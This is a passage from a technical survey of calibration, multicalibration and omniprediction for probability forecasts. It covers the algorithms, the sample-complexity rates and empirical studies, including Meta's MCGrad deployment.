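| SCDL | All, for users who round | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |

With $m$ bins, the estimated frequency in each bin is off by about $\sqrt{m/T}$. The binned ECE adds up the errors from all the bins, but the SCDL includes only those from bins near a user's threshold. These bins are a fraction of about $\sqrt{m/T}$ of the total, so the SCDL's total error is about $m/T$. This allows a much finer grid, with $m$ near $\sqrt T$.

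The improvement over the binned ECE is mainly theoretical. If the constants hidden in these rates were equal, the logarithm would outweigh the faster rate for samples of fewer than roughly 20 million cases. In the paper's experiments, though, the SCDL had the smallest estimation variance in most settings. Unlike proper calibration, it also still tracked regret when the best relabelling was not increasing.

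### Outcomes with many categories

A skin lesion can be any of several diseases, so a forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each disease, that add up to 1. Full calibration requires that among cases with the same list, each disease occurs as often as predicted. If we round the probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible lists for two diseases, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty, so checking the frequencies for every list soon becomes impractical.

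Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed to check only differences that could change a decision. A predictor is *decision calibrated* for a family of losses $\mathcal{L}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde y,k_{\ell'}(p(x)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_{\ell'}(p(x)))\big]\quad\text{for all }\ell,\ell'\in\mathcal{L}\text{ with the same actions},$$

where $\tilde y$ is again a simulated outcome. Users can then calculate their average loss in advance, and they can't gain by acting as if they had another loss from the family.

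A user with $K$ actions divides the possible lists into $K$ regions, one for each action. Decision calibration for all losses with $K$ actions means that in every such region, the average forecast for each category matches its frequency. A doctor with three treatments and ten possible diseases depends on only 30 averages. The predictor must get these averages right for every set of regions that a three-action loss could produce, but Zhao and colleagues show that the data required grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories.

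Weaker conditions in common use are decision calibration for narrow families of decisions. Many developers check only whether the category predicted as most likely is correct as often as its probability implies. That is enough for someone who either names a category or abstains for a fixed penalty. Checking each category separately works for users whose decision concerns one category, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecast that passes this check can still cause large regret in other decisions.

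*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) bounds what users could save by consistently swapping one action for another. When decision calibration is only approximate, this bound is proportional to the number of actions, so the protection is weaker for users with more actions. Even when decision calibration is exact, there may be better ways to use the forecast. The alternating forecast is decision calibrated for a treatment cost of 0.4, because everyone is treated and both the average forecast and the illness rate are 1/2. Yet relabelling would save this user 0.2 per patient.

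### Acting on a forecast that passes only some tests

A user who knows only that a forecast passes certain tests can't tell which relabelling would help. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, asked what a cautious user should do in that position. Let $Q$ be the set of all functions $q(v)$ that could be the outcome frequency at prediction $v$, given the tests that the forecast passes. The cautious rule $k$ has the lowest average loss in the worst case:

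$$\min_k\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[q(p)\,\ell(1,k(p))+(1-q(p))\,\ell(0,k(p))\big].$$

If the tests include the regions for the user's own actions, the cautious rule is the best response, and passing further tests doesn't change this. In the treatment problem, the average forecast only needs to be right both among the patients above the threshold and among those below it. If the forecaster has instead checked the averages in some other set of bins, the cautious user should act on the average forecast in each bin and ignore differences within it. If only the overall average is known to be right, the cautious user should choose whichever single action is best for the whole group.

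The least-squares forecast for the four-type population shows how caution can help. It gives 1/8 to a quarter of the patients, 3/8 to half and 5/8 to a quarter. Least squares guarantees that its residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with its predictions. These two equations leave one number $s$ undetermined, and the outcome frequencies at the three predictions must be

$$q(\tfrac18)=\tfrac12-s,\qquad q(\tfrac38)=s,\qquad q(\tfrac58)=1-s,\qquad 0\le s\le\tfrac12.$$

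At a treatment cost of 0.25, the best response leaves only the patients with a forecast of 1/8 untreated. Its average loss is $0.1875+\tfrac14(\tfrac12-s)$, which could be as high as 0.3125. The cautious user instead treats everyone, for an average loss of 0.25 whatever $s$ is. No rule can guarantee a lower loss, because at $s=1/4$ every group has a risk of at least 0.25.

In this population $s$ is 0, the worst case for the best response, so acting cautiously is better by 0.0625 per patient. If the forecast had been calibrated, with $s=3/8$, acting cautiously would have been worse by 0.031.

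Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious rule on bike-rental data, using a neural network's forecasts of demand and three possible staffing levels. On ordinary test data, the rule's average payoff was 0.463, against 0.474 for the best response. They then altered the outcomes to lower the best response's payoff as much as possible while keeping the residual uncorrelated with the predictions. The cautious rule's payoff was then 0.412, against 0.393 for the best response. Because the researchers constructed this worst case, the experiment can't show how often the cautious rule would do better in practice.

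## Learning such a predictor: algorithms and the data they need

A forecaster can start from any predictor, even one that gives everybody the same probability, and make it multiaccurate, calibrated or multicalibrated. The forecaster finds a test that the predictor fails, corrects the predictions along that test, and repeats. Each correction reduces the average squared distance to the true probabilities, $\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-p(x))^2]$. This distance starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the corrections have to stop. Nobody can observe the distance, but a forecaster can track the decrease by measuring the squared error on fresh data, because the two differ only by $\mathbb{E}[p^*(x)(1-p^*(x))]$, which is the same for every predictor.

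### The weak learner

Four groups can be checked one by one, but a class like all decision trees of depth five is too large to check this way, so the algorithms use a *weak learner* to search it. The weak learner has two parameters, $\rho$ and a smaller number $\sigma$. If some test in $\mathcal{C}$ has an average product of at least $\rho$ with the residual, the weak learner returns a test whose average product with the residual is at least $\sigma$. Otherwise, it returns nothing. It is called weak because the test it returns doesn't have to be the best one.

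An ordinary learning algorithm fitted to the residuals can often do this job, and Kim and colleagues used such algorithms as their auditors. For algorithms that accept only yes/no labels, Gopalan and colleagues describe a standard trick, which is to give each case a random label of +1 or −1 whose average equals the residual. For example, a patient with a forecast of 0.3 who falls ill has a residual of 0.7 and gets the label +1 with probability 0.85. A test that correlates with these labels also correlates with the residual.

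The results below assume that the weak learner meets its definition. If it misses a test it should have found, the procedure stops too early and the predictor may not have the promised property.

### Multiaccuracy: one test at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues devised the basic procedure. It assumes the class contains $-c(x)$ whenever it contains $c(x)$, so that a correction can lower predictions as well as raise them.

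1. Run the weak learner on the current residuals.
2. If it returns a test $c$, replace $p(x)$ with $p(x)+\sigma c(x)$, and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
3. Repeat until the weak learner returns nothing.

When the procedure stops, no test has an average product above $\rho$ with the residual, so the predictor is multiaccurate for any tolerance $\alpha\ge\rho$. To see that it does stop, compare the squared distance before and after one correction:

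$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p-\sigma c)^2\big]=2\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(p^*-p)\big]-\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[c^2\big]\ge 2\sigma^2-\sigma^2=\sigma^2.$$

Moving a prediction back into the range from 0 to 1 brings it closer to $p^*$. The algorithm therefore makes at most $1/\sigma^2$ corrections, which is 400 for $\sigma=0.05$. If the initial forecast is 1/2 for everyone, the squared distance starts at no more than 1/4, and the limit falls to 100.

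In the four-type population, a forecast of 3/8 for everyone is 1/8 too low for patients with the first feature. They make up half the population, so the average product of their group's test and the residual is 1/16. If $\sigma=1/16$ and the weak learner returns this test, the correction raises their forecasts by 1/16, which reduces the squared distance from 0.1719 to 0.1660.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy: alternate with recalibration

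Recalibration replaces each prediction with the outcome frequency in its level set, which reduces the squared distance by at least the square of the ECE. Recalibration can destroy a predictor's multiaccuracy, and correcting for multiaccuracy can destroy its calibration. Alternating between the two steps still can't return to an earlier predictor, because both steps reduce the same distance.

The procedure of Gopalan and colleagues runs as follows.

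1. Correct the predictor until it is multiaccurate.
2. Round its predictions to a fine grid and estimate the ECE.
3. If the estimate is above $3\alpha/4$, replace each grid value with the outcome frequency there and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop and return the rounded predictor.

Rounding makes it possible to estimate the frequencies, but it can move predictions away from $p^*$, so the grid has to be very fine, with a spacing of $\alpha^2/16$. For $\alpha=0.1$ this means 1,600 values. Each recalibration then still reduces the squared distance by at least $\alpha^2/8$. If the whole run makes $S$ corrections and $R$ recalibrations,

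$$S\,\sigma^2+R\,\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\le 1.$$

The weak learner runs $S+R+1$ times, since each multiaccuracy phase ends with a call that returns nothing. Because $\sigma$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the total is of order $1/\sigma^2$, the same as for multiaccuracy without calibration.

### The alternation on four types

In the four-type population, least squares can do all the multiaccuracy corrections at once. The alternation then takes two steps.

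| Step | Type 00 | Type 01 | Type 10 | Type 11 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the base rate | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.172 |
| Correct by least squares | 3/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.141 |
| Recalibrate each level set | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Least squares reduces the distance only slightly, but it separates the types with different risks, so recalibration recovers the true risks and the procedure stops.

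The recalibration step has to be free to change the order of the predictions. Isotonic regression, which the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes, preserves that order and would not be enough here. Type 01 has the lowest least-squares forecast but a higher risk than types 00 and 11, so isotonic regression gives all three their average risk of 1/6. The resulting forecast of 1/6, 1/6, 1 and 1/6 is calibrated, with a squared distance of 0.042. But it is no longer multiaccurate, because patients without the first feature have an average forecast of 1/6 and fall ill at a rate of 1/4.

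In a second round, fitting least squares to the new residuals and adding the result to the forecast gives 1/6, 1/3, 5/6 and 1/6. The types are now in the right order, so isotonic regression recovers the true risks. This works because the second fit corrects a forecast that is already non-linear.

A method that keeps only one linear score can never get there. Statisticians call a predictor of the form

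$$p(x)=u(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad u \text{ non-decreasing},$$

a single-index model. Isotron, an algorithm from 2009, fits such a model by alternately updating the weights and refitting $u$. In this population the only forecast that is both calibrated and multiaccurate is the true risk. The second feature raises that risk from 0 to 1/2 for patients without the first feature, which requires $w_2>0$. It lowers the risk from 1 to 0 for patients with the first feature, which requires $w_2<0$. So no single-index model can satisfy both conditions, and Isotron, which can stop only when both hold, runs forever.

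Gopalan and colleagues state this impossibility result for every tolerance below 1/10, but 1/10 is too high. The forecast of 1/6, 1/6, 1 and 1/6 is a non-decreasing function of the least-squares score, so it is a single-index model. Its ECE is 0 and its multiaccuracy error is 1/24, so the result holds only below some threshold no larger than 1/24.

### An early trial on artificial data

Gopalan and colleagues also tried a simple version of the alternation, in fewer than 100 lines of Python. They used linear regression for the multiaccuracy step and, despite its limits, isotonic regression on a fresh sample for recalibration. Cases with outcome 0 came from a mixture of two or four well-separated bell-shaped clusters, and cases with outcome 1 from the same mixture shifted by one unit. Each linear regression used 3,000 points, and each recalibration used 1,000.

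The table compares the single predictor from the alternation with linear models that the researchers fitted separately for each loss.

| Data | Predictor | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, 2 dimensions | Separate linear models | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| | Alternation, 4 rounds | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.65 | 0.635 |
| | One least-squares model | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
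| 4 clusters, 4 dimensions | Separate linear models | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| | Alternation, 5 rounds | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 clusters, 10 dimensions | Separate linear models | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| | Alternation, 3 rounds | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

The alternating procedure's losses were mostly close to those of the separate models, and sometimes lower because its predictor need not be linear. A single least-squares model matched the separate models on squared loss but had twice their logistic loss. The exponential losses are hard to interpret because, under the usual definition, choosing action 0 for everyone gives a loss of only 1. The trial used three artificial data sets and had no error bars, so it is a proof of concept. It shows that standard tools can carry out the procedure and that a few rounds may be enough.

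### Multicalibration: one group at a time, level by level

For multicalibration, the corrections apply to *cells*. A cell is the set of members of one group who receive the same prediction. The following version is for groups with yes/no membership and keeps every prediction at a multiple of $\alpha/2$.

1. Find a group whose multicalibration error is above $\alpha$. This error is the sum, over the group's cells, of the cell's share of the population times the gap between its prediction and its outcome frequency.
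2. In every cell of that group where the gap is at least $\alpha/2$, replace the prediction with the outcome frequency, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\alpha/2$.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

Consider a cell with population share $s$ and gap $r$. Moving its prediction to the outcome frequency reduces the squared distance by $s\,r^2$, and rounding gives back at most a quarter of this, because the rounding error is at most half of $r$. The cells with gaps below $\alpha/2$ contribute less than $\alpha/2$ to the group's error, so the corrected cells contribute more than $\alpha/2$. One round therefore reduces the squared distance by at least

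$$\tfrac34\sum s\,r^2\;\ge\;\tfrac34\Big(\sum s\,|r|\Big)^2\;>\;\tfrac{3}{16}\,\alpha^2,$$

where the sums run over the corrected cells. There can be at most $16/(3\alpha^2)$ rounds, or about 2,100 for $\alpha=0.05$.

In the earlier example of groups G and H, the forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 were too extreme for H and not extreme enough for G. Each group's error of 0.05 exceeds $\alpha=0.04$. Correcting H changes its forecasts to 0.4 and 0.6 and reduces the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.005. Correcting G then changes its forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 and reduces the distance to 0.

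Step 1 is the difficult part when the class is large. The usual solution is to run the weak learner separately on each level set, but level sets multiply quickly. If every returned test divides each level set in two, 20 rounds turn one level set into a million. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that splits level sets along the returned tests and then merges those with similar outcome frequencies. As Gopalan and colleagues summarise the analysis, the algorithm keeps about $1/\delta$ level sets, where $\delta$ is roughly $\alpha\sigma^2$. Each stage takes one call per level set and reduces the squared error by about $\delta$, so there are at most about $1/\delta$ stages. The total is of order

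$$\frac1{\delta^2}=\frac{1}{\alpha^2\sigma^4}.$$

Ignoring constants, this comes to 16 million calls with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, compared with 400 for multiaccuracy or calibrated multiaccuracy. These are upper limits for the best algorithms that Gopalan and colleagues knew of, so the true difference may be smaller. Weak learning is also harder, because it must work on level sets that may contain as little as a fraction $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ of the population, here one patient in 40,000. Gopalan and colleagues guess that calibrated multiaccuracy could easily need 100 times less data than multicalibration in practice.

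### How many cases each goal takes

Early bounds on the data needed were very large. Okoroafor and colleagues estimate that the 2022 alternating algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ cases for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is 10 trillion at $\varepsilon=0.05$. This is mainly because of the fine grid. The published bound for one recalibration is of order $1/\alpha^8$ cases, and the algorithm may recalibrate on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ times, each with fresh data. For multicalibration, the published bounds ranged from $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ when converted to a common scale.

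By the end of 2026, researchers had largely settled how much data each goal takes. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, proved that order $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration. Lu and colleagues determined the rates for calibrated multiaccuracy in November. In the table, a fixed predictor always gives the same forecast for the same features, while a randomised one draws its forecast from a distribution that depends on the features.

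| Goal | Cases needed | At $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8,000 | 8 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictor, small test class | about $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 2,947 | 6.3 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 1,789 | 5.7 times |
| Omniprediction for proper losses | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 400 | 4 times |

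These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing goals but not for planning a study. They also leave out a term of order $\log|\mathcal{C}|/\varepsilon^2$ for the number of tests. With a million tests, this term would add about 5,500 cases to every row. The figure for fixed calibrated multiaccuracy would also be multiplied by 2.4, because that rate contains the cube root of $\log|\mathcal{C}|$.

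Learning is much easier with only a few yes/no groups. With $k$ groups, there are at most $2^k$ combinations of memberships, and a forecaster can predict the outcome frequency in each. This gives multicalibration from on the order of $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ cases. The method works well for the two features of the four-type population, which have only four combinations, but ten groups can have 1,024.

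**Where the exponents come from.** Estimating one frequency to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. The other rates are this number times the number of separate levels the predictor has to get right. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, multicalibration has 20 levels and calibrated multiaccuracy has between 4 and 8.

In Collina and colleagues' hardest case for multicalibration, the risk rises along an ordered feature in nearly $1/\varepsilon$ small steps, and the predictor must follow every step to be multicalibrated on a modest collection of groups. Each step contains about $\varepsilon$ of the population, so collecting $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases on each takes $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases in total. Plain calibration needs only $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, because a constant forecast of the base rate is enough.

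Calibrated multiaccuracy allows the predictor to be coarser. Suppose that the risk is very close to a known straight line $b(x)$ and that the only test is $x$ itself. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-b)^2\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(p-b)(p-y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[p\,(p-y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\,(p-y)\big].$$

One term on the right is a calibration test and the other combines the multiaccuracy test and a constant, so both are of order $\varepsilon$. The predictions therefore stay within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the line, which is close enough to distinguish about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ levels. Getting each level right to within $\varepsilon$ takes $\varepsilon^{-1/2}\times\varepsilon^{-2}=\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ cases in total. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved this lower bound for fixed predictors in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, and Lu and colleagues extended it to randomised ones.

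### What random rounding saves

Lu and colleagues match that lower bound by rounding predictions at random. Ordinary rounding to $m$ values adds an error of about $1/m$, and estimating the outcome frequencies for those values from $n$ cases adds about $\sqrt{m/n}$, as with the binned ECE. The total error is smallest when $m\approx n^{1/3}$, where it is about $n^{-1/3}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases.

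Random rounding that is correct on average, which the SCDL also uses, preserves multiaccuracy but can disturb calibration. For example, among the cases rounded to 0.5, forecasts rounded up from 0.45 are now too high, and those rounded down from 0.55 are too low. Lu and colleagues space the grid so that these errors nearly cancel at every value, which leaves an error of only about $1/m^2$. With $m\approx n^{1/5}$, the total error is $n^{-2/5}$, so $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ cases are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$.

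The drawback is that two patients with identical records may get different forecasts. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this makes a predictor harder to audit and conflicts with the aim of trustworthiness. Drawing one forecast for each distinct record and keeping it does not always preserve calibration, as their example shows. Half the population is of a type that never has the outcome, and the other half is of a type that always does. The predictor gives the first type a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a forecast of 2/3 otherwise, and it reverses these probabilities for the second type. The outcome then occurs for 1/3 of the people forecast 1/3 and 2/3 of those forecast 2/3, so the ECE is 0. But if each type gets one fixed forecast of 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is at least 1/6.

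The problem comes from types that are common enough to matter but too rare for a direct estimate of their risk. For each type, Noarov and Roth's algorithm calculates a confidence interval for the risk and allows only forecasts close to it. Common types have narrow intervals, so fixing their forecasts changes little. Rare types have wide intervals, but each carries so little weight that their errors average out. This produces a fixed multicalibrated predictor from the optimal number of cases, $1/\varepsilon^3$.

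For calibrated multiaccuracy, however, Lu and colleagues prove that fixed predictors need more data than randomised ones. For a randomised predictor, multiaccuracy constrains only the average forecast at each $x$, while calibration applies to the forecasts actually drawn. A fixed predictor has one forecast at each $x$, so both conditions apply to the same number, and a rich enough test class forces it to distinguish at least about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ levels. When $\log|\mathcal{C}|$ reaches about $1/\varepsilon$, calibrated multiaccuracy no longer needs less data than multicalibration, and all three rates are of order $1/\varepsilon^3$.

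An algorithm reaches the optimal rate for fixed predictors, but it can take exponential time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found the algorithm's construction in a run of about 24 hours, and Lu and colleagues checked the proof. The lower bound of $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ holds only when the number of tests grows at least as fast as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of tests with intermediate values, such as age, the optimal rate is still unknown but lies between $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$.

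### Why the measure of calibration matters

Omniprediction needs less data than calibrated multiaccuracy, which is one way to achieve it. Gibbs and Tibshirani attribute the extra data requirement to a conflict between calibration and multiaccuracy. Verifying that the ECE is small takes many cases at each predicted value, so the predictor can have only a few distinct values, but multiaccuracy requires enough values to follow the tests.

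The conflict goes away if one measures calibration by threshold tests, as proper calibration does. A threshold test pools all the cases on each side of a cut-off, so the number of distinct predictions doesn't matter. By replacing the ECE with proper calibration, Okoroafor and colleagues achieved omniprediction from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the benchmark rules. Learning the best rule for one yes/no decision takes about as many cases, so serving every user at once takes hardly more data than serving one. Their predictors were randomised, and Noarov and Roth later obtained deterministic ones at the same rate.

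Gibbs and Tibshirani give a more direct method for *proper* losses, which are losses whose expected value is minimised by reporting the true probability. Apart from minor technicalities, every proper loss is a mixture of the losses of users with different thresholds, so it is enough to fit a good benchmark rule for each threshold on a grid and combine the rules into one predictor.

Suppose there are just two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.6, each with a rule that classifies a patient as above it or not. If both rules put a patient above their thresholds, the forecast should be above 0.6. If neither does, the forecast should be at most 0.2. If only the rule for 0.2 does, the forecast should be above 0.2 and at most 0.6. The rules contradict each other only when they put a patient above 0.6 but not above 0.2. The method then places the forecast according to how often the outcome occurred among all such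 patients. The predictor is fixed, and the method doesn't have to estimate a frequency at every forecast value.

Rates for different error measures are not directly comparable. Collina and colleagues show that multicalibration takes only $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ cases, or 89 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, when error is the average squared gap instead of the average absolute gap. But an average squared gap of 0.05 means a typical gap of 0.22, so most of the apparent saving comes from a looser standard.

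### When checking is harder than learning

The multicalibration rate of $1/\varepsilon^3$ is for a learner that can go through all the tests one at a time, which is impossible for large classes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can access the class only through a procedure that finds its best-fitting rule for any weighted data set, a stronger tool than a weak learner. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, which measures how varied its rules are. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, while a learner with unlimited computation needs about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=400$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 3.2 million cases compared with 168,000. Okoroafor proves that when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to the procedure can do substantially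 better.

A regulator who wants to check someone else's predictor can easily estimate the multicalibration error of one group by adding up the absolute errors over its cells. Finding the worst group in a large class is harder, because it requires knowing the direction of each cell's error, which can vary from group to group. With $m$ predicted values, there are $2^m$ combinations of directions. The best-fitting procedure can find the worst group for each combination in a single call, but trying every combination takes about a million calls for 20 predicted values and a trillion for 40.

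Okoroafor proves that no algorithm avoids this in general. Estimating the multicalibration error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, even for classes in which the best-fitting rule can be found very quickly. An efficient method would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. About $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough, so the difficulty is computational. So for some classes, it is easier to train a new multicalibrated predictor than to check whether an existing one is multicalibrated.

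A regulator can get around this problem in two ways. One is to estimate the swap version of the error, which allows a different group at each predicted value. The search then splits into one problem per value and takes only $2m$ calls, or 40 for 20 values. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if it is small, the ordinary error is small too, but if it is large, the ordinary error could still be small or large.

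The other way is to check only calibrated multiaccuracy. For a predictor with a limited number of values, computing the ECE requires no search over groups. Finding the largest multiaccuracy error takes two calls, one for forecasts that are too low and one for forecasts that are too high.

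## What experiments on real data show

Correcting a trained model for multicalibration helps most when the model is badly calibrated or when there is a lot of data. On small tabular data sets, ordinary training or simple recalibration often does about as well. Most studies measure calibration error or average loss, and few test whether the correction would lead to better decisions.

### When ordinary training is enough

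In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison. They used five tabular data sets (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits), two collections of text and two of images. For each they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women, or online comments that mention Muslims. Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst group, calculated both with ten bins and with a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins.

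The study compared ordinary training with three simple recalibration methods, including isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores. It also tested the original multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and a newer family of algorithms, by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, that treats multicalibration as a game between two players.

In more than 40,000 runs on tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in every group. For these models, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit data, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on the mortgage data. The table gives the smoothed error of the worst group for the survey of medical visits, with overall accuracy in brackets.

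| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.084 (86.2%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.101 (86.0%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.097 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.090 (86.6%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.218 (84.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) |
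| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.186 (83.8%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.122 (83.1%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) |

Hansen and colleagues found no improvement in the first three models that they could distinguish from chance. The other three started with much larger errors, and the original algorithm reduced all three to 0.104. But the algorithm's results are identical for all six models. The most likely explanation is that the chosen setting reserved all the training data for the correction step and left none for training the model, so the algorithm built the same predictor from scratch each time.

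That predictor is not very informative. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same survey, reports that the outcome occurs in 17 percent of cases, so always predicting no would be right 83 percent of the time. At a threshold of one half, the multicalibrated predictor is right 83.5 percent of the time, which is hardly better. It is also less accurate than the support vector machine, whose worst-group error is nearly twice as large.

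How much an algorithm appears to help also depends on how error is measured. For the decision tree, the game-based algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when measured with smoothing.

**The need for held-out data.** A model that already fits its training data closely makes few errors there to correct, so the correction needs fresh labelled cases. Hansen and colleagues tried holding out between 5 and 100 percent of the tabular training data. For neural networks on the mortgage data, getting the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. This trade-off was clearest when 40 to 80 percent of the data went to the correction. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and a full search took one to two hours on 100,000 held-out cases, whereas isotonic regression has no settings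 to search.

**Images and text.** Multicalibration helped larger models more, when 20 or 40 percent of the training data was held out. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for an image model that detected cancer in lymph-node tissue. For a model that classified Amazon reviews, the error fell from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, but accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.8 percent. For a model that detected toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error most, from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 0.043.

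The later *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested corrections fitted on labels that carry only partial information about the outcome. The correction used 40 percent of the data on tabular datasets and 20 percent on images and text. It was especially useful because predictors trained on such labels started with larger calibration errors, which is consistent with the earlier results on where corrections help.

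**Medicine.** The experiments on the survey of medical visits and on tissue images don't test a risk score that doctors use to choose treatments. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others of a system for managing high-risk patients. The system's calibration differed by race, so using the same threshold for extra care can give racial groups unequal access to that care. Hansen and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers on the practical problems of applying multicalibration, one by Barda and others and one by La Cava and others. These papers used small models or only one or two data sets.

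### The deployment at Meta

Tax and colleagues, mostly at Meta, developed MCGrad because engineers there struggled to say which groups to protect. MCGrad needs only a list of features. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's errors, using the features and the current prediction as inputs. A tree can split on both, so it can pick out a group at a particular level of predicted risk, as a multicalibration test does. MCGrad then adds the trees' output to the prediction and repeats, because the new predictions may have new errors. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

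The researchers measured success with a statistic from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025). Within each group, it sorts the cases by prediction and finds the range of predictions with the largest total residual. It divides this total by the amount expected from chance and takes the highest result across groups. Errors at neighbouring predictions can cancel, as in the threshold tests of proper calibration.

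The table shows the average reduction in this error on 11 public data sets, each with 11,000 to 3.2 million cases. Every method started from a logistic regression.

| Method | Groups built from all features | Groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| One ensemble of shallow trees, given the groups | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm, given the groups | 1% | 36% |
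| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad also reduced log loss by an average of 10.4 percent. Some of this gain may not come from multicalibration, because a large ensemble of trees can learn patterns that a logistic regression can't represent. Limiting MCGrad to one round raised log loss by about 2 percent or more on eight data sets, but it also made the ensemble much smaller. Comparing MCGrad with an equally large ensemble trained in the ordinary way would separate the two explanations.

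Tax and colleagues say their results contradict two of Hansen and colleagues' findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. The results conflict less than this suggests. On the survey of medical visits and the credit data, which both teams used, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3 and 4 percent. Its largest reduction, 93 percent, was on employment data with 3.2 million cases, 16 times as many as in Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset. The teams also measured error differently. Dividing by chance variation gives more weight to small errors in large groups when they are unlikely to be due to chance, while a plain worst-group error can come mostly from noise in a small group.

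**Offline results.** Meta's engineers used stored test data to evaluate models from one of the company's machine-learning platforms with and without MCGrad. They evaluated 120 models in the first period and 65 in the second.

| Measure | Share of models improved | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 86%, then 86% | −54%, then −58% |
| Log loss | 89%, then 80% | −1.4%, then −0.9% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 77%, then 75% | +0.3%, then +0.1% |

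The last measure shows how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above those without it. For a typical model, calibration error fell by more than half, while log loss and ranking hardly changed. Some models got worse, and in the second period the ECE rose by at least 26 percent for the worst tenth. When the researchers inspected a sample of such models, they found mostly mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations.

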